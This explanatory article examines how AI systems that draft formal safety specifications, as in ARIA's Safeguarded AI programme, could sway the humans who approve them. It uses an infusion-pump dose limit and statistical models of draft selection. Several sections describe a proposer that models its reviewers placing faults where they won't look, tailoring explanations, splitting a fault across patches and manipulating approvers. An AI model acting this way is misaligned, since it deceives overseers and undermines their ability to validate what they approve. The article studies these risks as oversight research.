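# Influence over human approvers when AI systems propose formal specifications

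## How AI-proposed specifications reach a human approver

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which engineers aim to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within stated limits. Unlike testing, which can find failures but can't rule them out, a proof can rule them out, provided that someone has first written the limits and a description of the system's environment in a formal language. This writing takes scarce experts a long time, so several designs have AI do the drafting. An AI system (the proposer) writes the formal text and an explanation of it, a person or group (the approver) accepts or rejects the formal text, and a proof then establishes that a controller or program complies with it.

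A proof guarantees only what the approved specification states, so any mistake in the specification carries over into the guarantee. The approver also learns about the specification largely through material that the proposer wrote. An AI proposer can therefore influence the approval through how it drafts and explains the specification, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### World model, specification and verifier

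The field takes its vocabulary from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which builds every guarantee from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and responds to an AI system's outputs. The *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

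An infusion pump, for example, is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. Clinicians want it to deliver at most 10 ml in any 60 minutes, and the specification should state that limit. The world model describes how much of the drug enters the patient when the software sends commands to the pump's motor, based on assumptions about the motor, the tubing and the clock. The verifier checks that the pump stays within the limit in every case the world model allows. Without a world model, engineers could verify only claims about the software's outputs, not claims about the dose the patient receives.

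The AI might propose a slightly different limit of at most 10 ml in each clock hour. $D(a,b)$ is the volume delivered between minutes $a$ and $b$, counting from midnight.

- Wanted: $D(t,\,t+60) \le 10$ for every time $t$.
- Proposed: $D(60k,\,60k+60) \le 10$ for every whole number $k$.

A pump that delivers 10 ml from 13:50 to 14:00 and another 10 ml from 14:00 to 14:10 satisfies the proposal, because each clock hour contains only 10 ml. The patient receives an overdose of 20 ml in 20 minutes, double the intended dose, even though the proof that the pump satisfies the proposal is correct. The proposal allows at most 20 ml in any 60-minute window, because such a window overlaps at most two clock hours.

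The example is useful because the two formulas overlap so much. Both allow a steady flow of 10 ml an hour and a total of 240 ml between one midnight and the next. Every pump that meets the wanted limit also meets the proposed one. The formulas differ only when delivery is concentrated around the top of an hour, which a reviewer who tries ordinary cases may never test.

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks that the specification says what people need. The pump passes verification but fails validation, which even a good verifier does not perform. Dalrymple and colleagues put the gap between what designers specify and what they intend first in their list of reasons to worry about advanced AI. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when someone optimises for it, and conclude that a specification may need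 to be highly accurate if a strong optimiser will work against it. A controller tuned to deliver the drug as fast as the rules permit would find the loophole at the top of the hour without being told about it.

Errors in the world model can be partly quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps should give confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the system will meet the specification in the real world. With one-minute steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in ten thousand, that bound is about 0.87 for a day of pumping. The calculation does not account for the chance that the specification itself is wrong. The closest they come to addressing this is to suggest verifying against several specifications, or a distribution over them, which would help with the pump if at least one had the right limit.

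### One proposal, from request to deployment

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) shows the whole route from AI-proposed specification to human approver in one diagram. The document is the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. The programme aimed to produce a "gatekeeper", a safeguard built by AI that lets an autonomous system act only within limits that people have agreed.

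The process starts with people talking to fine-tuned models. A deliberating group discusses risks and benefits with one, and expert users discuss how the environment works with another. Other models extract material from scientific papers and data. In the pump example, clinicians ask in plain words for at most 10 ml in any 60 minutes. At this stage the clinicians are setting the requirements, and there is no formal specification to check yet.

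The proposer then writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the shared store of specifications and world models. Software can check that the patch is well formed and that its terms fit the existing definitions. The clock-hour formula passes these checks because it is valid as a formula.

The next step is to explain the formula in plain language. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple assigned one line of machine-learning work the task of translating human language into formal language "and vice versa", so the same kind of system may well produce both the formula and its explanation. A natural explanation of the clock-hour draft would be "the pump never delivers more than 10 ml an hour". That sentence fairly summarizes both the draft and the request, so the approver can't use it to tell them apart. At this point, nobody checks the explanation against the formula unless the approver does.

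Human review follows. Dalrymple's diagram puts the patches into a version control system, which records every change, "with human auditing and code review of all patches". This review is the only opportunity for validation before deployment. The reviewers must compare a formal text with a need that exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose. For the pump, a reviewer must understand what "every whole number $k$" means for a dose, but the people who know the drug often aren't comfortable reading formulas. It also matters whether the review is an independent audit, meaning that its errors don't correlate with what the proposer has learned about the reviewers.

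On approval, the patch joins the full safety specification. Later stages take it as given.

Machines do almost all the work in the proof stage. AI systems search for a controller together with a *certificate*, which is data that lets a simple program, the proof checker, confirm that the controller meets the specification. The checker is small enough for engineers to formally verify it too. In Dalrymple's diagram, the models that draft specifications and world models are limited to roughly human level, while those on the proof side may be "potentially strongly superhuman". This difference makes sense because the checker rejects bad proofs, so a capable but unreliable prover can do little damage, whereas only human reviewers can catch errors in the drafts.

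Finally, the hospital switches the pump on. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and having a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving deployment for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. These measures are good protection against a worn motor or a blocked line, but they do nothing about the clock-hour fault. At 14:10 the pump has delivered exactly the volume that the world model predicted, so the monitor detects no anomaly, and verifying the system again against the same specification will succeed as it did the first time.

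### How the paper ranks human audit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide "if successfully implemented". For world models, Level 0 leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data, and Level 1 uses a black-box simulator. At Level 2, a learned model generates causal models, and engineers test whether it gives enough credence to those that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that are "fully audited by human domain experts". Level 4 replaces the experts' judgement with formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. At Level 5, the specification covers all possible worlds, so no world model is needed.

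The scale for specifications goes up to Level 7, a complete encoding of everything that humans might want. The relevant level here is Level 5, which covers specifications assembled from parts that AI has synthesised and people have audited. It ranks above hand-written specifications for limited properties (Level 3) and logical formulas that rely on uninterpreted neural networks for some of their concepts (Level 4), and below only comprehensive hand-written specifications (Level 6) and the complete encoding. For the pump, a one-line dose limit that a person writes unaided is at Level 3, while an AI's composite specification for the whole device is at Level 5 if a person has audited it.

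That ordering assumes that the human audit works. If it does, the ordering is reasonable, because a composite specification can cover far more than anyone would write by hand. But "human audited" only means that someone performed an audit. If reviewers accept a large share of faulty drafts, a Level 5 specification could easily be worse than a short Level 3 one whose author knew what every symbol was for.

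Level 10, the top of the verifier scale, requires a proof short enough for humans to read and check. According to the paper, Level 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, and not the proof itself. The design therefore lets people stop reading proofs, but they must still read specifications and world models, for which no such small checker exists.

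The paper proposes that AI systems could help readers by suggesting specifications, criticising the suggestions of others, or generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. The delivery at 13:50 and 14:00 is such a case, and a machine would find it quickly if it had both formulas. But when the clock-hour draft is the only formal text, the machine has no second candidate to compare it with.

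### Two versions of ARIA's thesis

In the 2024 thesis Dalrymple called the mathematical models "a root of trust for the system's certification", and drew the consequence that teams of humans must audit them. This in turn constrained the modelling language, which had to suit formal methods and still be readable by people. One of his sample specifications gives an idea of what such an audit involves. In slightly simplified notation, it requires

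$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AI controller}) \ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{do nothing})\big) < 10^{-4}$$

or in words, a chance below one in ten thousand that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been fine had it done nothing. An approver has to accept the definition of harm, the threshold, the do-nothing baseline and the entire world model that produces the probabilities. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an illustration. Still, applied to the pump it has an unpleasant property: a patient who would come to harm without the drug doesn't count towards the probability at all, overdose or no overdose. It takes a moment to see this even in a formula of one line.

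The original programme had three technical areas. TA1, Scaffolding, was to build the languages, interfaces and proof checker. TA2, Machine Learning, was to fine-tune frontier models for drafting, proving and control. TA3 was to apply the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. TA2 was later dropped, and in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every recent frontier model had beaten his expectations, so much of what TA2 was meant to develop would probably arrive "by default". He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would pick no team for the main phase.

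Ammann, his successor as programme director, wrote version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into TA1, now called Tooling, and renumbers Applications as TA2, with cybersecurity as the initial focus. To explain the change, Ammann cites the speed of AI progress and the reduced likelihood of timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow. The goal is therefore broader and more modest. It is to build a toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware and models.

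Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Dalrymple's 2024 plan already called for people to review every patch, but human reading is now a larger share of the work because proof has become much easier and reading hasn't. Dalrymple also intended specifications to be drafted by near-human-level models, fine-tuned for the job inside a single secure institution, whereas the new plan relies on general frontier agents. Ammann lists this among the open questions. The approach assumes that agents can help a great deal without anyone trusting them blindly, yet how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

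In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a formal verification of the code behind the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers used a mix of models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker confirms each step. The project took four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the compiled program. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the text that has to be taken on trust, which is the specifications plus the description of the machine, runs to about 26,000 lines. If this figure from a secondary report is right,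 there are about 250 lines of proof for each line that people must get right by reading. That saves a huge amount of human effort, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read with full attention.

The DeepMind team also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into an isolated copy of the code, and the system proved the buggy versions insecure. This tested the specifications as well as the prover, because the buggy code would have satisfied a specification that was too loose. This is real validation, but it can only check for faults that someone has already found.

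### The work on interaction and deliberation

TA1.3, one of two parts of ARIA's Tooling area that deal directly with the people who approve specifications, covers interaction between humans and AI. In 2024 it was a plan for a professional-grade interface through which people could state goals, edit models, review guarantees and write new specifications when the old ones fell short. Ammann's version lists six capabilities. Mixed human-AI teams should be able to write formal text while moving back and forth between it and informal intent. Elicitation tools should help stakeholders put into words what they want, including knowledge that is tacit or spread over several parties. Auditing tools should bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. What Ammann calls scalable oversight should direct reviewers' attention to where it is most needed and keep the origin of each choice open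 to inspection. The other two capabilities are iteration and run-time monitoring.

For the pump, the capability that matters is auditing. If a tool showed a timeline of the worst delivery the clock-hour draft permits, a nurse could see the fault in seconds without doing any algebra. TA1.3 is meant to handle much more than single formulas. If it succeeds, Ammann writes, a small team will "reliably steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of agents. No team can read all of that work, so the interface has to select what people look at, and the quality of the approval depends on that selection.

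ARIA is also funding checks from outside the specification. The current call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A central red team will attack each verified system. The attackers aren't limited to what the specification counts as a breach, so they can help find what it left out.

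TA1.4, sociotechnical integration, concerns whose approval counts. Dalrymple moved this work into TA1 when he revised the first thesis in 2024. He worried that a recipe for making AI obey arbitrary specifications would be dangerous if the people affected had too little say in them. The teams were to develop ways for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risk, to suggest bargaining solutions where their interests conflict, and to make go/no-go decisions on deployment. Ammann keeps the deliberation and bargaining, and adds the problem of making a proof credible to parties who didn't produce it and a concern with institutions that can hold the users of such tools to account over time. Among the six teams that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists as creators, Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick studies how to aggregate safety preferences using social choice theory, and Aviv Ovadya's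 at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications produced by public deliberation.

Ammann's test for TA1.4 is whether specifications end up close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". For the pump, public deliberation can settle whether 10 ml is the right ceiling and how small the chance of a breach has to be. Patients, nurses and the manufacturer may well disagree about both, so a fair procedure is worth having, but it doesn't protect against the clock-hour formula. A panel could deliberate carefully, vote for 10 ml in any 60 minutes, and still get a pump that delivers twice that, because the error is introduced after the vote, in a line of formal text that most of the panel can't read.

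## Why approval by people can bring human modelling back

A drafting mistake like the clock-hour formula can occur anywhere, including where reviewers usually look. But if the drafting system has picked up information about its reviewers, its faults will tend to be where reviewers don't look. AI safety researchers call such information a *human model*, meaning any representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or behave, whether engineers built it in or the system learned it.

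Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They ran no experiments and didn't intend their arguments to be decisive. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task, but the core of their argument applies to any system that produces designs for people to judge, including one that proposes formal specifications.

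### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences from the procedures people use to evaluate them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, which they may not be able to put into words. The procedures are stand-ins for those preferences, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. For the infusion pump, the actual preference is that no patient receives an overdose, and the procedure is for a reviewer to read a formula and its explanation and try a few cases.

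Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a human model built with machine learning that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a description of an outcome. A system that optimises against this model will find descriptions that get a yes, and the harder it optimises, the weaker a yes becomes as evidence of what people want.

They then imagine using an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't certain it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and test it on data from a made-up city, then on more outlandish data. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the developers now run the system on the real city and build what it proposes?

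Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far developers should trust an impressive transit design depends heavily on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it doesn't, the design is probably impressive because it is good. If it does, the design may be good or may merely suit the people judging it, and when the two differ, the developers should worry that they are getting a design that merely suits them. The bias is towards such designs because the developers can test designs only with their own judgement and have no independent measure of whether a design gives people what they want.

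Bayes' rule makes the point precise. The odds that a design is good, given that it looks good, are

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{looks good})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{looks good})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{looks good}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{looks good}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Knowledge of transit raises the first ratio on the right, because more of the designs are good to begin with. Knowledge of the judges lets bad designs look good more often, which pushes the second ratio towards 1. At 1, good and bad designs pass equally often and approval carries no information.

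The developers need what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant explain independence through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, so the audit becomes less independent.

People also prefer not to be fooled, so a system that had learned human preferences perfectly would avoid fooling them. But a lot then depends on the system having learned this one preference correctly. If it hasn't, Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to fool people to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to compose than a good one. This will often be the case with specifications. For example, a counter that resets on the hour is simpler to program, and to prove things about, than a running total over a sliding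 60 minutes, and its description reads just as well.

### Optimisation inside the system and around it

The problem can remain even without a human model. If developers notice a flaw in a transit design, they will reject the design, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions of the system whose flaws the developers don't notice, even if none of the versions contains information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation.

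In-loop optimisation happens inside the system, which can test candidate designs against its own model of the judges before anyone sees them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider it much more worrying, because the pressure is stronger and comes up more often. That seems right for specifications too. A hospital might send a draft back five times, while a proposer with a good model of the hospital's reviewers could discard thousands of drafts internally.

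They compare this to studying for an exam, with the audit as the exam and human models as the past papers. If a student studied the material, the score is a fairly good measure of what the student knows. The same score from a student who studied past papers mostly measures skill at passing the exam, and the higher it is, the less it can be trusted as a sign of knowledge.

### How knowledge of approvers reaches the proposer

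A system that drafts specifications can come to model people in at least three ways: pretraining on human text, training on approvals, and revising a rejected draft until it passes.

A language model learns a lot about how people read and what they overlook before any approver is involved, because it is pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks, code reviews and advertising. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, a world that software builds from rules, would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. ARIA's current plan uses general frontier agents, which are trained on human text. They may well have learned that readers take "10 ml an hour" to describe a rate, or that people like to test with round numbers. Pretraining doesn't by itself favour drafts that exploit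 these habits, but any process that does favour them can draw on this knowledge.

Training on approvals can push a model towards modelling its reviewers. If developers use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that earned a reward, and they reward every accepted draft, training will strengthen whatever helped drafts pass. Correctness helps, but so do reassuring explanations and faults that lie where these particular reviewers never test, and the reward is the same in each case. Developers wouldn't need a special study to collect this data, because the log of patches and verdicts in a process like Dalrymple's would be a convenient training set.

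Repeated revision can select for faults that a reviewer misses, even when the proposer contains no information about people. Suppose a simple program generates dose limits mechanically and a nurse rejects them until one looks right. She rejects a limit of 100 ml an hour, then one that allows 10 ml every minute, and then accepts the clock-hour formula. The program has learned nothing, but she has approved a formula with a fault she doesn't notice. How often this happens depends on the number of drafts and on how many faults reviewers catch. In practice the proposer would be a language model that processes the nurse's comments before it tries again, so each rejection would give it information about her within the same session, and some of the outer-loop pressure would move into the loop.

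None of this requires the AI to have intent. The AI learns from whatever is in its pretraining text, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward, and the reviewers themselves do the selecting during revision. Intent affects how a system later uses the knowledge. Without intent, the faults that survive are the ones that people miss, and many may be harmless. A system that pursued its own goal could choose a fault that people would miss and that served the goal. It could also spread the fault over several patches that each look fine.

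Kumar and Garrabrant discuss deliberate manipulation separately, as a possible result of bugs in an otherwise sound design. They argue that a good psychological model makes it much easier to predict what mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook. They also think that modelling humans is very close to manipulating them "in design space", so a small implementation error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

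A harmless proposer is less reassuring for formal specifications than for letters, for example. An accidental ambiguity in a letter usually does no damage, but an approved specification goes to an optimiser, which can exploit a loophole whether or not it was deliberate.

### What a formal architecture removes

Kumar and Garrabrant include approaches "with clear formal specifications" in their list of existing work that doesn't rely on human modelling. This is correct for the proof stage, where a proof checker judges the result. In the formula above, a bad proof has almost no chance of looking good, so acceptance is very strong evidence that the proof is good. The prover doesn't need to know anything about people to succeed. It could learn from the checker's verdicts alone, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves, and designers could keep it from any contact with people.

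Some information about people will reach the prover anyway. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them, and a prover that works on infusion pumps could infer a fair amount about hospitals. A prover built from a pretrained language model will have far more information than that, but the checker gives no extra credit for using it.

The claim that formal methods avoid human models depends on how the specifications are written. To get useful work from a system that doesn't model humans, someone has to turn vague tasks into well-specified problems, and Kumar and Garrabrant want this done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". They admit that it is hard to see how to automate this step without modelling humans. AI-proposed specifications automate it, and current plans do so with models trained on human text. The architecture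 therefore brings human modelling back when specifications are drafted, although the proof stage still avoids it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a reason to expect this in a 2021 debate with Garrabrant. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. Physics requires little human modelling and marketing requires a lot. Translating a nurse's request into a formula falls in between, because the translator has to work out what she meant. Explaining the formula back to her is closer to marketing, since a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes and is likely to misunderstand. A system that ignored its audience might write that for every whole number $k$, the volume delivered between minute $60k$ and minute $60k+60$ doesn't exceed 10 ml. This is accurate, but a nurse could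 understandably approve it without seeing the problem.

Human modelling can also return through the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect will have to include human behaviour in many cases. They doubt that anyone could build a model of humans that is both highly accurate and readable, so they propose a nondeterministic model. It gives a set of things that each person might do, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for all of them. For the pump, the world model could say that a nurse may press any button at any moment. This human model is crude, but anybody can inspect it, and the proposer needs hardly any psychology to write it. Approvers should worry instead about the information about them that is stored, unlabelled, in the proposer's weights.

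Tools for checking specifications need human models as well. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes an AI assistant that would generate counterexamples to the current draft, chosen for instance by "predicted surprise for the human". This is sensible, because the clock-hour formula permits countless deliveries, and a nurse ought to see the one that would surprise her, the 20 ml dose in 20 minutes. But the assistant can only find it by predicting her reactions, and sorting the same predictions in reverse gives a list of faults that she wouldn't notice.

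Ammann is aware of the danger and doesn't want to automate world modelling fully, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and possible scheming. He would instead have narrow AI systems assist human experts, ideally with formal models that humans can fully audit. A narrow system trained mainly on a modelling language might contain little information about its reviewers. But the 2026 programme plan relies on general frontier agents, so this protection is weaker now than when Ammann wrote the reply.

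Another of Ammann's safeguards limits how much an AI can communicate. Critics had worried that a very capable system could hide dangerous effects inside a solution that passes verification. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that solution or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, engineers could cap the information in the system's choice. This works for solutions because the specification defines what counts as correct, but no such standard exists for a draft specification. The proposer chooses the wording, the definitions and the explanation, and even a choice among 1,024 acceptable versions of one clause carries ten bits.

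In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one commenter asked how anybody could write a safety specification that stops AIs from exploiting human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows what the number should be. Ammann's reply implies that a formal solution is a long way off. In it, Ammann excludes chatbots from the problems that guaranteed safe AI is suited to, arguing that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The proposer's explanations, which are the most direct influence on approvers, are also in natural language, so the method can't currently cover them.

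### Whether oversight is worth the modelling it brings

Shah accepted much of Garrabrant's worry and drew a different conclusion from it. Their 2021 debate turned on feedback about process, in which people judge how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. Garrabrant pointed out that such feedback teaches a system a good deal about the people giving it. Shah agreed, and guessed that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten while adding about 1% in sales or marketing. (He said that he had made the ten up.)

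Shah thought human oversight was worth this drawback. Without that oversight, a system could reach good results through reasoning that no one understands. He considered a science-only AI safer while systems were only somewhat smarter than humans, but it might not stay ignorant of people. A far more capable system with goals might want more resources and so have a reason to learn about people, which it could do very quickly. With human oversight, developers can at least hope to have trained a system that is really trying to help.

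Garrabrant thought that twenty years of serious work might let people tell, from a system's internals, whether it was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was modelling humans for a legitimate purpose or in order to manipulate them. He therefore thought a ban on thinking about humans would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Both men expected the approach without human models to fail, but Garrabrant wanted to keep it open because no other plan satisfied him either. Their disagreement depended on how well people will be able to inspect an AI's reasoning, and they did not resolve that question.

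For drafting specifications, Shah has the stronger case. The task already involves thinking about people, so Garrabrant's ban can't be applied, and removing oversight would lose its benefits while keeping most of the human model. Provers can follow the ban with little loss. Overseeing a proposer's reasoning still doesn't solve the problem, though. If developers train the proposer on the overseers' verdicts, the overseers become a second group of approvers, and the proposer may learn to produce reasoning that they like.

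Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise a more basic objection, that a system without human models may not be much use. Even if someone had fully solved theorem proving, it isn't obvious how that would produce a better future. In an earlier written reply, Shah put the point in terms of information. Picking out the behaviour that people want from all possible behaviours takes many bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and they will necessarily understand people well.

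A small experiment by Shah and Micah Carroll supports this. They used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players have to coordinate closely, to test whether agents that train by playing with copies of themselves can work well with people. According to *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), modelling humans was important, and even a naive human model helped significantly. Cooperating in a cooking game is very different from drafting dose limits, but the pump example also suggests that modelling people helps. A proposer that understood nurses would know that anyone who asks for at most 10 ml in 60 minutes means any 60-minute period, whatever time it starts.

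Human modelling therefore affects both ratios in the formula. It raises the share of good drafts, because the proposer gets closer to what people meant, but it also makes bad drafts harder to spot. Nobody has shown in general which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how the proposer learns to model people. Knowledge from pretraining contributes to both effects, whereas training on approvals specifically rewards getting drafts approved, so the risk grows fastest there. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded that human modelling should be done very well or not at all, and that this should be decided early, but a proposer can hardly avoid modelling people.

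### A fixed text that outsiders can audit

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that approvers can inspect what they are approving, which people can rarely do with AI. Ammann concedes that the gap between intent and specification affects guaranteed safe AI, as it does most approaches to AI safety, but argues that this approach makes the specification "fully explicit and auditable by different humans". In Constitutional AI, by contrast, developers train a model on written principles, but it remains unclear how those principles translate into behaviour. With an explicit specification, a wide range of people can give feedback, and parties that don't trust each other can each check the guarantee.

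This is a good reply, and it weakens Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. An AI system that acts in the world or chats with users can behave differently with each observer. A formula is the same for everybody, so a fault stays hidden only if every reader misses it. The formula also stays the same over time. Five years later, an auditor with better tools and a background that the proposer never had data on can examine the same text that the first reviewers approved. If the clock-hour formula were public, one sceptical engineer in another country would be enough to expose the fault.

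If outside auditors ask the proposer (or a similar model) what a clause means, though, it may tailor its explanation to each of them, which partly removes the advantage of a single text. Auditors also share habits with the original reviewers, so a model with general knowledge of how people read has information even about auditors it has never encountered. A new auditor therefore isn't automatically independent. Publishing a specification doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it, particularly if it is tens of thousands of lines long. Ammann also sees a benefit in developers reusing one specification across many AI systems, which spreads the cost. Reuse gives more people a reason to read the text, but any fault they miss goes into every system that uses it.

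Outside audits also lose some of their independence once people act on them. When an auditor finds a fault, the developers will correct the draft and probably adjust the proposer too, which makes the auditor part of the outer loop. If the finding is public, it may end up in the training text of later models. An open archive of audits therefore helps the next auditor but could also give later models a detailed record of what auditors check.

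## What happens when proposals are selected for approval

An approver who picks the best-looking of many drafts, or sends a draft back until it looks right, uses approval as a proxy for quality. This works less well the more a draft's appeal depends on things unrelated to its quality. A small statistical model quantifies the problem, and since 2024 several teams have trained language models on human or simulated approval and measured the results.

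### The best of a hundred drafts

Suppose every draft has a quality $V$ and an appeal $P$, where $P$ is everything else that raises its approval score, such as a fluent explanation or a fault where nobody tests. The approval score is $A = V + P$. Assume $V$ and $P$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_P$, so an average draft scores zero. The approver sees $A$ but wants to know $V$.

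To estimate it, write $V = bA + R$ and choose $b$ so that the remainder $R$ doesn't correlate with $A$. That requires

$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2}$$

because $P$ adds to the variance of the score and nothing to its covariance with $V$. For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so $R$ averages zero whatever the score is, and

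$$E[V\mid A]=A\cdot\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and appeal vary equally, a high score is on average half quality and half appeal.

Suppose the proposer writes 100 independent drafts and the approver picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With $\sigma_V=\sigma_P=1$, the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt2$, so the winner scores about 3.55 on average and its expected quality is half that. If $\sigma_P$ is 2 instead, the standard deviation is $\sqrt5$ and the expected quality is only a fifth of the winning score.

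| $\sigma_P$ (with $\sigma_V=1$) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Chance that the winner is worse than an average draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | practically zero |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | about 1% |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | about 11% |

The winner in the last row looks much better than the one above it, but its quality is lower. Even 10,000 drafts don't fully make up the difference. With $\sigma_P=2$, the winner among them has a quality of about 1.72, slightly below what 100 drafts gave when appeal varied less.

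Under these assumptions, the most popular draft is still better on average than one picked at random, however large $\sigma_P$ gets, and adding more drafts never makes it worse on average. Choosing it does harm only if approval is flawed in some further way.

### When the assumptions fail

One way is for quality and appeal to pull against each other. The clock-hour formula, for instance, may come with a nicer description than the correct one. If $V$ and $P$ have correlation $\rho$, the fraction becomes

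$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\rho\,\sigma_V\sigma_P}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2+2\rho\,\sigma_V\sigma_P}$$

With $\sigma_V=1$, $\sigma_P=2$ and $\rho=-0.75$, the standard deviation of the score is again $\sqrt2$, so the best of 100 drafts scores 3.55, as in the middle row of the table. Its expected quality is $-0.89$, well below that of an average draft. An approver who looks only at the scores can't tell the two situations apart. A positive correlation instead raises the expected quality of the selected draft. This is also plausible, since a proposer that understands the task well will often explain it well.

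The model can also fail when a trick is rare but very effective. Suppose appeal is zero for most drafts, but one draft in 100 has an appeal of 10 because it happens to hit a blind spot. The average quality of the selected draft then falls from about 1.39 with ten drafts to about 1.09 with 100, because a set of 100 probably includes a draft with the trick, which beats every draft without it.

Drafts from a single language model aren't independent. If all hundred misread the request in the same way, choosing among them won't correct the mistake. The calculation also assumes the pool of drafts stays the same, but training on the approver's choices changes it.

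### What one approval is worth

Because one loophole can spoil an otherwise excellent specification, it can be more useful to sort proposals into adequate and faulty ones than to average their quality, and to ask how often an approved proposal is adequate. The answer depends on the false approval rate $f$, the share of faulty proposals that the approver accepts. If half of all proposals are adequate and the approver accepts 90% of those, Bayes' rule gives

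$$P(\text{adequate}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times f}$$

With a false approval rate of 20%, this is 82%. With a rate of 60%, it falls to 60%, only a little better than the 50% the approver started with.

To the approver, this decline can look like progress, because the share of all proposals that pass rises from 55% to 75%. The same rise would occur if reviewers stayed as sharp as before and the share of adequate drafts went up from 50% to 79%. An organisation that tracks only its acceptance rate cannot tell which of these happened.

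A more persuasive proposer can still be worth having. If 80% of its drafts are adequate, then even with a false approval rate of 60%, 86% of what the approver accepts is adequate, slightly more than the 82% above. To judge whether a proposer is an improvement, an approver therefore needs an estimate of the quality of its drafts as well as its false approval rate.

Resubmission weakens review even if nobody becomes more persuasive. Suppose a faulty proposal comes back after each rejection with a fault still in it, and each review independently has a 20% chance of missing the fault. The chance that at least one of five reviews lets it through is

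$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

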